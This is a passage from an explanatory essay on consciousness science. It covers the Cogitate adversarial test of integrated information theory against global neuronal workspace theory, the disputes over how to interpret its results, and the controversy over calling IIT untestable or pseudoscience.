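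Both theories' predictions about synchrony failed. The preregistered measure checks whether the rhythms of two brain areas keep a steady phase relation from trial to trial. It found only early, brief, low-frequency links, which mostly reflected the brain's immediate response to a new picture. A second measure, which tracks whether signal strengths rise and fall together, did find prefrontal links at about the time GNWT predicted. But the researchers added that measure after the first had not found the predicted links, so its result does not confirm the prediction and would need to be tested in another experiment.

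Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment never compared seen with unseen pictures. This makes IIT's successful predictions weaker evidence for it, because almost any theory would predict that visual cortex holds information about a picture in plain view. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to challenge the theories, not to find the brain's signature of consciousness, and that no one can blame a failed prediction on faint pictures. Their reply is a good reason to count the failed predictions as evidence against the theories, but it does little to strengthen the evidence from the successful ones.

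### Replies from the two camps

In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) describes how each side explained its failures. Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the synchrony prediction was unsupported but doubted that the data could test it. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with several hundred in prefrontal cortex, and the team had relaxed its registered rule about which electrodes to include. The three also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies.

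Dehaene attributed GNWT's failures to electrode placement and coarse signals. He also questioned whether participants had experienced each picture for as long as it was on screen. If they had already stopped being aware of an irrelevant picture, its disappearance would not have changed their experience, so GNWT would not predict a second burst. All parties had agreed beforehand to assume that awareness lasted as long as the picture did. In a separate experiment, the consortium used a surprise memory test to check that people consciously saw the irrelevant pictures, but remembering a picture does not show how long someone was aware of it. Dehaene's doubt is therefore reasonable, though it would have been more convincing before the results came in.

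### Did the experiment test the theories?

Hakwan Lau, one of the main writers of the 2019 statement, reviewed the consortium's paper for *Nature* in July 2023 and posted his review online the next month. The review's title begins "Where is the 'posterior hot zone'?" (The Transmitter, *Hakwan Lau*). The posterior hot zone is the region where IIT places consciousness. The New York Times (2025) reported Lau's complaint that the consortium had not carefully specified where in the brain it would test each theory. He thought it hard to argue that the project "really tests the theories in a meaningful way".

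The consortium answered in September 2023 on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers. In the published article, Ferrante and colleagues also say that they concentrated on posterior and prefrontal cortex because the predictions differ most there, and that both camps accepted the predictions and criteria in advance. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had published the plan before the results came out, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

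Agreeing on predictions in advance stops theorists from changing them later, but it does not show that the predictions follow from the theories. The article itself gives Lau some support. When the team tested whether prefrontal signals add information, it left out the inferior frontal sulcus, a fold of prefrontal cortex, because it belonged to an extended version of IIT's region. Yet that fold contained the only electrode counted as prefrontal that responded at both the start and the end of a picture, though it responded earlier than GNWT predicts. GNWT has a similar problem. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, a 2025 paper by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues based on a public debate, Dehaene calls it a common error to equate the workspace with claims about prefrontal areas, since it also includes parietal cortex.

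Joel Snyder, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The New York Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues largely concede this. Some higher-order theories also predict that prefrontal cortex represents what a person sees, so the missing orientation signal counts against them too. Local recurrence theory, like IIT, predicts that visual areas represent this content, so the successful prediction about posterior cortex does not favour IIT over local recurrence theory.

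Lau had a stake in the debate he was reviewing. He defends a higher-order theory and had attended the March 2018 workshop, where participants discussed higher-order theories alongside the two that the project later tested. The 2019 statement, which he co-wrote, had called for reviewers without conflicts of interest, but the field is small and *Nature* chose him. His objection still has to be judged on the evidence, some of which supports it.

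### How far a result reaches

Supporters of a theory tend to credit the whole theory when it passes a test and blame the measuring equipment when it fails. Chis-Ciure's Measure Centrality Index is meant to prevent this. The first version, in 2024, ranked measurements by how much of a theory would have to change if a prediction based on them failed, from nothing to the theory's core. Version 2.0 applies the same scale to successful predictions.

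By elementary probability, a result can support a claim only if some other result would have counted against it. Suppose theory K makes a result E more likely than its rival H does, so that P(E | K) > P(E | H). Under each theory, the probabilities of E and not-E add up to 1, so P(not-E | K) < P(not-E | H), and failing to observe E must count against K. If E has a probability of 90% under K and 60% under H, observing E favours K by 1.5 to 1, while not observing it favours H by 4 to 1.

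Chis-Ciure turns this into a rule for what researchers may say in public. A successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that its failure would have counted against, and researchers must name those parts before they see the data.

The Cogitate synchrony test did not meet this standard. Ferrante and colleagues separate each theory's mathematical or computational core from its proposal about where and how the brain implements that core, and say that only the proposal about the brain can be tested directly. IIT's failed prediction therefore counts against the claim that sustained synchrony joins posterior areas, but not against Φ or the rest of IIT's mathematics. If the prediction had passed, however, nothing in the registered plan would have stopped supporters from claiming evidence for IIT as a whole. Chis-Ciure found the same asymmetry in a commentary by Dehaene, who held that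 the experiment could not test IIT's mathematics but took the prefrontal burst at the start of a picture as confirming the workspace theory.

The plan was also loose about synchrony, which Lau's objection about location does not cover. Its summary table required synchrony for all three picture durations, but the detailed analysis plans excluded the shortest. The table did not specify a frequency band, although the published article describes IIT as predicting fast "gamma" rhythms.

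How central the synchrony prediction was to IIT depends on the sense of "central". Chis-Ciure cites a 2026 map of IIT's claims in which it ranks as the most important claim about the brain. The map's first author had earlier judged all three Cogitate predictions quite peripheral, because they rely on so many extra assumptions. A prediction can be well connected to a theory's other claims and still be separated from its core by assumptions that are easy to give up.

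A Bayesian might object that it is often rational to blame a doubtful assumption before a theory's well-supported core. Chis-Ciure agrees, and requires only that a failed prediction count at least slightly against the core. But a theorist could then register a trivial risk to the core and still claim a success as support for it. The index would let readers see this, though they would still have to work out how strongly the success supports the core.

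### The other collaborations

McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness* describes a second large Cogitate study as under way. The Cogitate Consortium's *Publications* lists three datasets from the first experiment, released in 2025 and 2026, but no results from the second.

A separate project tests IIT against GNWT in animals, where researchers can record from individual neurons much more freely than in people. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published the plan for experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

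The collaboration between IIT and predictive processing may offer a sharper test than Cogitate did. IIT holds that inactive neurons can contribute to conscious experience as long as they are able to fire. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (2022), one experiment will examine whether they do, as IIT predicts and the two competing accounts do not. Few other theories would make that prediction, so Snyder's complaint would apply much less. Other laboratories will repeat each of the project's experiments at the same time.

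TWCF also funded a $3 million comparison of higher-order theories with theories that don't posit higher-order states, and a project comparing higher-order theories with one another. Stephen Fleming, another main writer of the 2019 statement, leads the second project with Axel Cleeremans.

### The programme and the 2019 advice

Potgieter hoped the programme would reduce the number of candidate theories, but he doubted that it would lead to "a single theory that tells us everything about consciousness", according to Quanta Magazine's *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (2019). The requirement for a workable experiment excluded at least one proposal, the quantum one, as the statement's advice on testability would suggest. IIT features in three of the five funded projects.

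*Why We Decided to Pick $2.5 Million of Grants Out of a Hat* (Potgieter and Cooper, 2022) describes a separate open call in which reviewers scored 50 proposals without knowing who had written them. TWCF discarded those below the median score and drew the winners at random from the remaining 27. Anonymous review guards against the favouritism that Michel and his co-authors feared, but the lottery gives expert judgment less weight than they wanted.

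The five large collaborations could not work that way, because they need particular theorists to take part. They grew out of workshops whose hosts often had a stake in the outcome. Koch hosted the first two at his own institute. Michel, Lau and Fleming also attended workshops, so the statement's warning about personal contacts applies to its own main writers too. The Templeton World Charity Foundation did pay for some scrutiny of the process. Its *Study of the Formation, Practice, and Effect of Adversarial Collaboration* records a grant of $139,692 to a University of California project, though a study commissioned by the funder is not quite an outside audit.

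Cushing, Cherkaoui and Lee raised financial conflicts of interest in an open letter in 2023. Cogitate's main protection against conflicts of any kind was to keep the theories' supporters away from the data, but the separation was incomplete. A web page about the Cogitate Consortium's paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Boly both as a supporter of IIT and as principal investigator at Wisconsin, one of the sites that recorded from epilepsy patients. Other people collected and analysed the recordings, and the failure of IIT's synchrony prediction gives little reason to think that anyone tilted the results in its favour. Still, the article's claim that theory-neutral teams conducted all the research is too strong.

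The programme followed the advice on publicity least well. The consortium presented its results at a public event in New York in June 2023, as it was submitting the paper to *Nature* and almost two years before the paper passed peer review. Fleming wrote a post about the project that September, and FORRT's *IIT vs. GNWT and the meaning of evidence in consciousness science* (2023) carries its abstract. He admired the project but said many researchers were worried about how it had been portrayed, and he questioned where its predictions had come from. Lau helped write the letter calling IIT pseudoscience, which appeared the same month.

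## The dispute over whether integrated information theory can be tested

In 2019, Michel and colleagues gave only one example of an untestable claim, that "an inactive set of logic gates could be conscious". Logic gates are the simple switches that make up digital circuits. The example comes from a 2014 exchange about integrated information theory (IIT). Several signatories later repeated the objection and named the theory, and by 2023 the argument had become a public fight over the word "pseudoscience".

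### How IIT reaches inactive logic gates

IIT is concerned with what a system's present state reveals about its past and future, given how the parts affect one another, and not with how active the parts are. A simplified example, which uses an early version of Φ, shows why this matters. Two units, A and B, can each be on or off. At every step, each unit copies the state the other was in one step earlier.

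If both units are off, both must have been off a moment ago. The present state leaves only one of four equally likely past states, so it provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the past. Taken alone, A's present state shows what B was doing but provides 0 bits about A's own past, and the same is true of B. All 2 bits therefore belong to the pair as a whole. The answer is the same if both units are on, because it depends only on the copying rule.

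If each unit copied itself instead, the pair's present state would still determine its past state, but each unit would provide 1 bit about its own past, and the pair as a whole would add no further information. *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure* (2014) gives the same values, 2 bits when the units copy each other and 0 when each copies itself.

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this kind of calculation to argue against the theory. He splits a system into two parts, randomises one and measures how much the next state of the other varies. He adds the result for the opposite direction, then looks for the split where the total is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part. The copying pair again scores 2 bits, but a large enough system that does the arithmetic behind error correction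 on CDs and DVDs would score higher than a human brain, because so much information crosses every split. He took this as a refutation of the theory.

Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Giulio Tononi accepted the conclusion and extended it, replying that even a flat square grid of simple gates would be conscious. Tononi also said that the relevant causal relations hold "whether the elements are on or off". Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, while the Φ of a single line of gates is tiny however long the line is.

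IIT's developers now define Φ differently. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), they start from properties they consider essential to every experience, such as being unified and specific, and look for their physical counterparts. One quantity, φₛ, determines which systems count as conscious wholes, and Φ then adds up the causal relations inside them. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) refines the first step by also requiring "differentiation", which is zero if the system's next state is certain.

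Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, gives a formula that applies to the copying pair under the refined measure. If each unit copies correctly 75% of the time, φₛ is about 0.66 in the theory's units, whether both units are on or both are off. If the copying is perfect, φₛ is zero.

By the same reasoning, a flawless grid of gates would no longer count as conscious. But real gates occasionally fail, and differentiation grows with the size of the system, so a large real grid could still count as conscious. The change is awkward for the theory's defenders because it reversed what the theory implies about flawless gates without any new observations of gates.

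### From the statement to the 2023 letter

In May 2019, three months after the statement appeared, 46 researchers wrote to the NIH about its plan for neuroethics. By a count of the names, 33 of them had signed the statement, including Stanislas Dehaene and Anil Seth. Their letter, *Open letter to NIH on Neuroethics Roadmap (BRAIN initiative) 2019* (2020), objects to the prominence of IIT in the plan's references. The letter's signatories accepted that consciousness is associated with complex brain activity in humans. They did not consider the extension of this claim to all physical systems "scientifically established or testable at the moment", and they wanted researchers to start with people, who can report what they experience.

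The letter also mentions that "58 authors" had recently expressed related concerns. The mention comes after the discussion of IIT, in a paragraph about inadequate funding for experiments, so the letter does not directly use the statement against the theory.

In *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory* (2020), Michel and Lau, two of the statement's main writers, name IIT as the source of the claim about inactive gates and cite the statement to show that many people consider it untestable. They distinguish two versions of the theory. "Empirical IIT" is the claim that measures of integrated information can help detect whether someone is conscious. "Fundamental IIT" is the claim that consciousness is identical with integrated information, as water is identical with H₂O. They consider empirical IIT plausible but think that accepting fundamental IIT takes "an unscientific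 leap of faith".

They mainly argue that evidence for the first version is not evidence for the second. People who are awake differ from people in a coma in memory, thought and behaviour as well as consciousness, so a measure that separates the two groups may be tracking any of these. GNWT could also explain the results if broadcasting information works best in a complex network.

Michel and Lau also argue that strictly identifying an experience with one causal structure fits badly with biology, where slightly different parts often do the same job. If the two are identical, changing a single connection among tens of thousands of units should produce a different experience. A supporter of IIT could reply that the difference would be too small to notice. That reply is consistent, but an experimenter who relies on people's reports could not detect such a difference.

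In September 2023 Hakwan Lau, Stephen Fleming and others released the letter calling IIT pseudoscience. By a count of the two author lists, 21 of the statement's 58 authors signed it. The letter cites the statement among its sources for the view that claims like the one about inactive gates are untestable. The citation is accurate, but the statement had used the example to make a point about funding priorities, and its signatories had not agreed to call any theory pseudoscience.

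The letter responded to news coverage of the Cogitate experiment, objecting that reporters had described IIT as a "leading" and empirically tested theory. It warned that public acceptance of IIT could affect abortion, the care of coma patients and debates about AI sentience.

In 2025 the critics published a fuller case under the collective name IIT-Concerned, in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025). They argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle, that nobody can compute Φ for a brain, and that the predictions researchers have tested do not follow from those core claims. They cite the letter to the NIH, which had made the weaker claim that IIT's extension to all physical systems was not testable "at the moment".

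Tononi and 21 co-authors replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025). They maintain that IIT accounts for experience in "objective, testable terms", and they attribute the attack to a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. That may be true of some of the critics, including Lau, but it does not answer the objection about testing, which a critic with no view about computation could also make.

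### Can anyone test the claim about gates?

Nobody can directly test whether a grid of logic gates is conscious, because the grid can't report an experience. Measuring its Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, would not help, because the dispute is about whether Φ amounts to consciousness.

The claim about gates can be tested indirectly, because it rests on the same principle that the collaboration between IIT and predictive processing plans to test in neurons. In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, Brette quotes Tononi's version of the principle, that a silent part of the brain may still contribute to experience, "but not if it is inactivated", meaning made unable to fire. If silent neurons turn out not to contribute, IIT's proponents will lose their reason for thinking that silent gates matter. If silent neurons do contribute, the principle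 will have passed a difficult test in brains, though someone could still doubt that it applies to circuits.

The 2023 letter also cites a more general obstacle, the "unfolding argument" of Adrien Doerig and colleagues. The connections in a brain form loops, and IIT requires loops for a high Φ. But a large enough network without loops can approximate the input and output of any network with them. The two networks would give the same answers to every question about their experience, yet according to IIT only one would be conscious. No experiment that relies on their answers could therefore show that IIT is right.

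Erik Hoel, who took his doctorate with Tononi and later wrote about IIT's limits, accepts that this is a serious problem. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, Hoel (2023) adds that he and Johannes Kleiner generalised the argument to every contemporary theory they knew of. Whenever a theory's predictions can vary while reports stay the same, someone can construct a counterexample. One solution he considers is to test theories only on systems already known to be conscious, such as human brains. That would leave much of IIT testable, but not the claim about gates.

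Aaronson, by contrast, thinks the claim is false. He compares IIT to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. Nobody would accept such a reading as a discovery about heat, because people use clear cases like boiling water to know what a thermometer should measure. For Aaronson, the lack of consciousness in a wall or a grid of gates is a clear case of the same kind.

Tononi had answered that science often overturns common sense and that a theory should be tested against established facts instead. His example was the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion but can be removed with little effect on consciousness. IIT explains this by the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules. Aaronson replied that patients' reports show only that the cerebellum does not contribute to *their* consciousness. The cerebellum might have its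 own, he argued, and ruling that out requires the same common sense that Tononi refuses to apply to the grid.

Aaronson is right that the same standard should apply to both cases. If common sense counts as evidence, the cerebellum supports IIT and the grid is evidence against it. If it doesn't, neither case is strong evidence. Critics must be consistent too. Anyone who rejects IIT because gates are obviously unconscious is treating the claim as tested and refuted, so they can't also call it untestable.

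Some of IIT's defenders try to make the claim easier to accept. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, including Seth, agree in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that Φ can rise without limit as an inactive grid gets larger. But they argue that such a grid would experience only an empty space, without change or even a sense of time, and that this is a minimal form of consciousness however high its Φ. Hoel says much the same. In his 2014 reply, Tononi instead stressed how much structure an experience of empty space contains. The newer reading is less startling, but it requires giving up the idea that Φ alone measures how conscious something is, and it is no easier to test.

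### Does an untestable claim make the theory unscientific?

Accepted theories can also have consequences that nobody can check. General relativity describes the inside of black holes, and no observer could report back from there. Physicists trust the description because the same equations have passed tests elsewhere. An untestable claim about logic gates would therefore not disqualify IIT if experiments could test the core of the theory another way, so the 2025 comment's other two objections are more important than the one about logic gates.

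Even sympathetic reviewers side with the critics on computing Φ. Michel and Lau had described the calculation as too demanding because the time it takes grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that Φ has no defined value for a brain. The formula needs the probability of each next state given only the present state. In most ways of modelling a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and the theory does not specify how to handle that dependence. The theory also requires researchers to search every possible way of dividing a system into parts and time steps, which no one has worked out how to do. Φ has been calculated only for small artificial systems.

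If Φ has no value for a brain, no measurement can contradict the value IIT predicts. This is a serious gap in a theory that is centrally about quantity. But a later version of the mathematics could close the gap, so it does not show that IIT is untestable in principle. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone will find such a version.

They also describe work that avoids Φ. In simple model networks, researchers can derive the causal structure directly from the connections. In a grid, the overlaps between connected groups of units have the same layout as the overlaps between regions in a person's visual field. IIT uses this match to explain why visual experience feels spatial. The explanation comes from the core of the theory and concerns people, who can report what they experience. It could lead to predictions about how altering connections in visual cortex would change the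 way space looks, although a match between two structures is not yet evidence that they are identical.

The Cogitate article partly supports the objection that the tested predictions do not derive from IIT's core, because it separates each theory's core from its proposals about the brain. Hoel replies that the objection applies equally to GNWT. He adds that critics notice problems in IIT because it is precise enough to have them. He suggests that a fully precise workspace theory would have to attribute consciousness to some absurd machine, such as an enormous mechanical bulletin board.

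Hoel has a good case against singling IIT out, but it is a weaker defence of IIT itself, because IIT still has the fault even if rival theories share it. The theories also differ in how much they depend on the untested part. A supporter of GNWT can study broadcasting in human brains without deciding what else might be conscious, whereas Fundamental IIT includes a claim about every physical system.

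### The word "pseudoscience"

A theory can be speculative or mostly untested without being pseudoscience, a word that usually also implies that the theory's supporters imitate science while protecting their ideas from scientific scrutiny. IIT's supporters do not fit that description very well. They helped design an experiment whose results could count against their theory, and they accepted that one of their predictions had no support. They have also revised their mathematics repeatedly, which can be a sign that they respond to problems or that the theory is hard to define precisely.

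The letter's signatories applied the label "pseudoscience" to IIT only "until the theory as a whole" becomes testable, and they wrote that they did not think the theory decidedly lacked intellectual merit. But few theories are testable as a whole, so by that standard the label would also fit GNWT and higher-order theories, which the signatories presumably did not intend. The title of the 2025 comment uses the milder word "unscientific".

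Hoel's complaint about the letter's treatment of the press is only partly convincing. He points out that the news articles it cited described the Cogitate results as mixed, and none said the experiment had confirmed IIT. But the letter objected to the suggestion that the experiment had meaningfully tested the theory. Its objection to calling IIT a "leading" theory is harder to defend. A critic of IIT writing for Medical Xpress (2023) had little doubt that it was one, and the survey of specialists at the field's main meeting supports this if "leading" means popular.

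The critics had reason to worry about publicity. Michel and Lau quote Christof Koch calling IIT a "gigantic step" towards finally resolving the mind–body problem. The 2019 statement had asked researchers to identify speculation as such, and a letter calling IIT's wider claims speculative would have done that. The evidence did not support the further accusation that the theory was pseudoscience. The accusation also carried a risk for everyone in the field. Hoel feared a "consciousness winter", in which outsiders would use the word "pseudoscience" against all research on consciousness.

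Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, critically examine the charge of pseudoscience and look for lessons the field could draw from the clash. Seth had signed both the statement and the letter to the NIH, so agreeing in 2019 that IIT's universal claims were untestable did not commit anyone to later calling the theory pseudoscience.

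### Judging IIT by its clinical use

The statement's advice to judge theories partly by their clinical applications is hard to apply to IIT, because IIT includes the claim about gates but also inspired one of the field's more useful medical tools.

The tool is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). A clinician stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse through the skull and records the electrical response from the scalp. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays near the stimulated spot and looks much the same at every electrode. In someone awake, it spreads further and varies more. PCI expresses that variety as a number, and clinicians have used it to assess brain-injured patients whose behaviour does not show whether they are conscious. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have developed PCI without some version of IIT.

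Critics answer that PCI does not test Φ, and Barrett and colleagues agree. They call PCI a proxy for Φ and object when researchers describe such measures as approximations. The possible error of an approximation can be calculated, as when physicists use Newton's laws instead of Einstein's to work out a rocket's path. No formula connects PCI to Φ, and nobody can calculate how far apart they are in a brain where Φ has no defined value. Measures of this kind reflect at most two of the six properties essential to experience according to IIT, and in simulations different proxies often move in opposite directions.

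Michel and Lau apply the same reasoning to a rival theory, GNWT. Its supporters once treated a brain wave called the P3b as a correlate of consciousness. Later experiments showed that each can occur without the other, but the P3b can still help clinicians assess patients.

PCI's success is therefore a reason to fund more research on brain complexity, but it gives almost no support to the claim that gates are conscious. The main idea behind PCI is older than IIT. In 1998 Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that conscious brain activity is both integrated and highly varied, without claiming to say what would be sufficient for consciousness in brains or in anything else. This history weakens the objection that IIT deserves credit for leading researchers to PCI, and that a funder who had rejected IIT for its stranger implications might have lost PCI as well.
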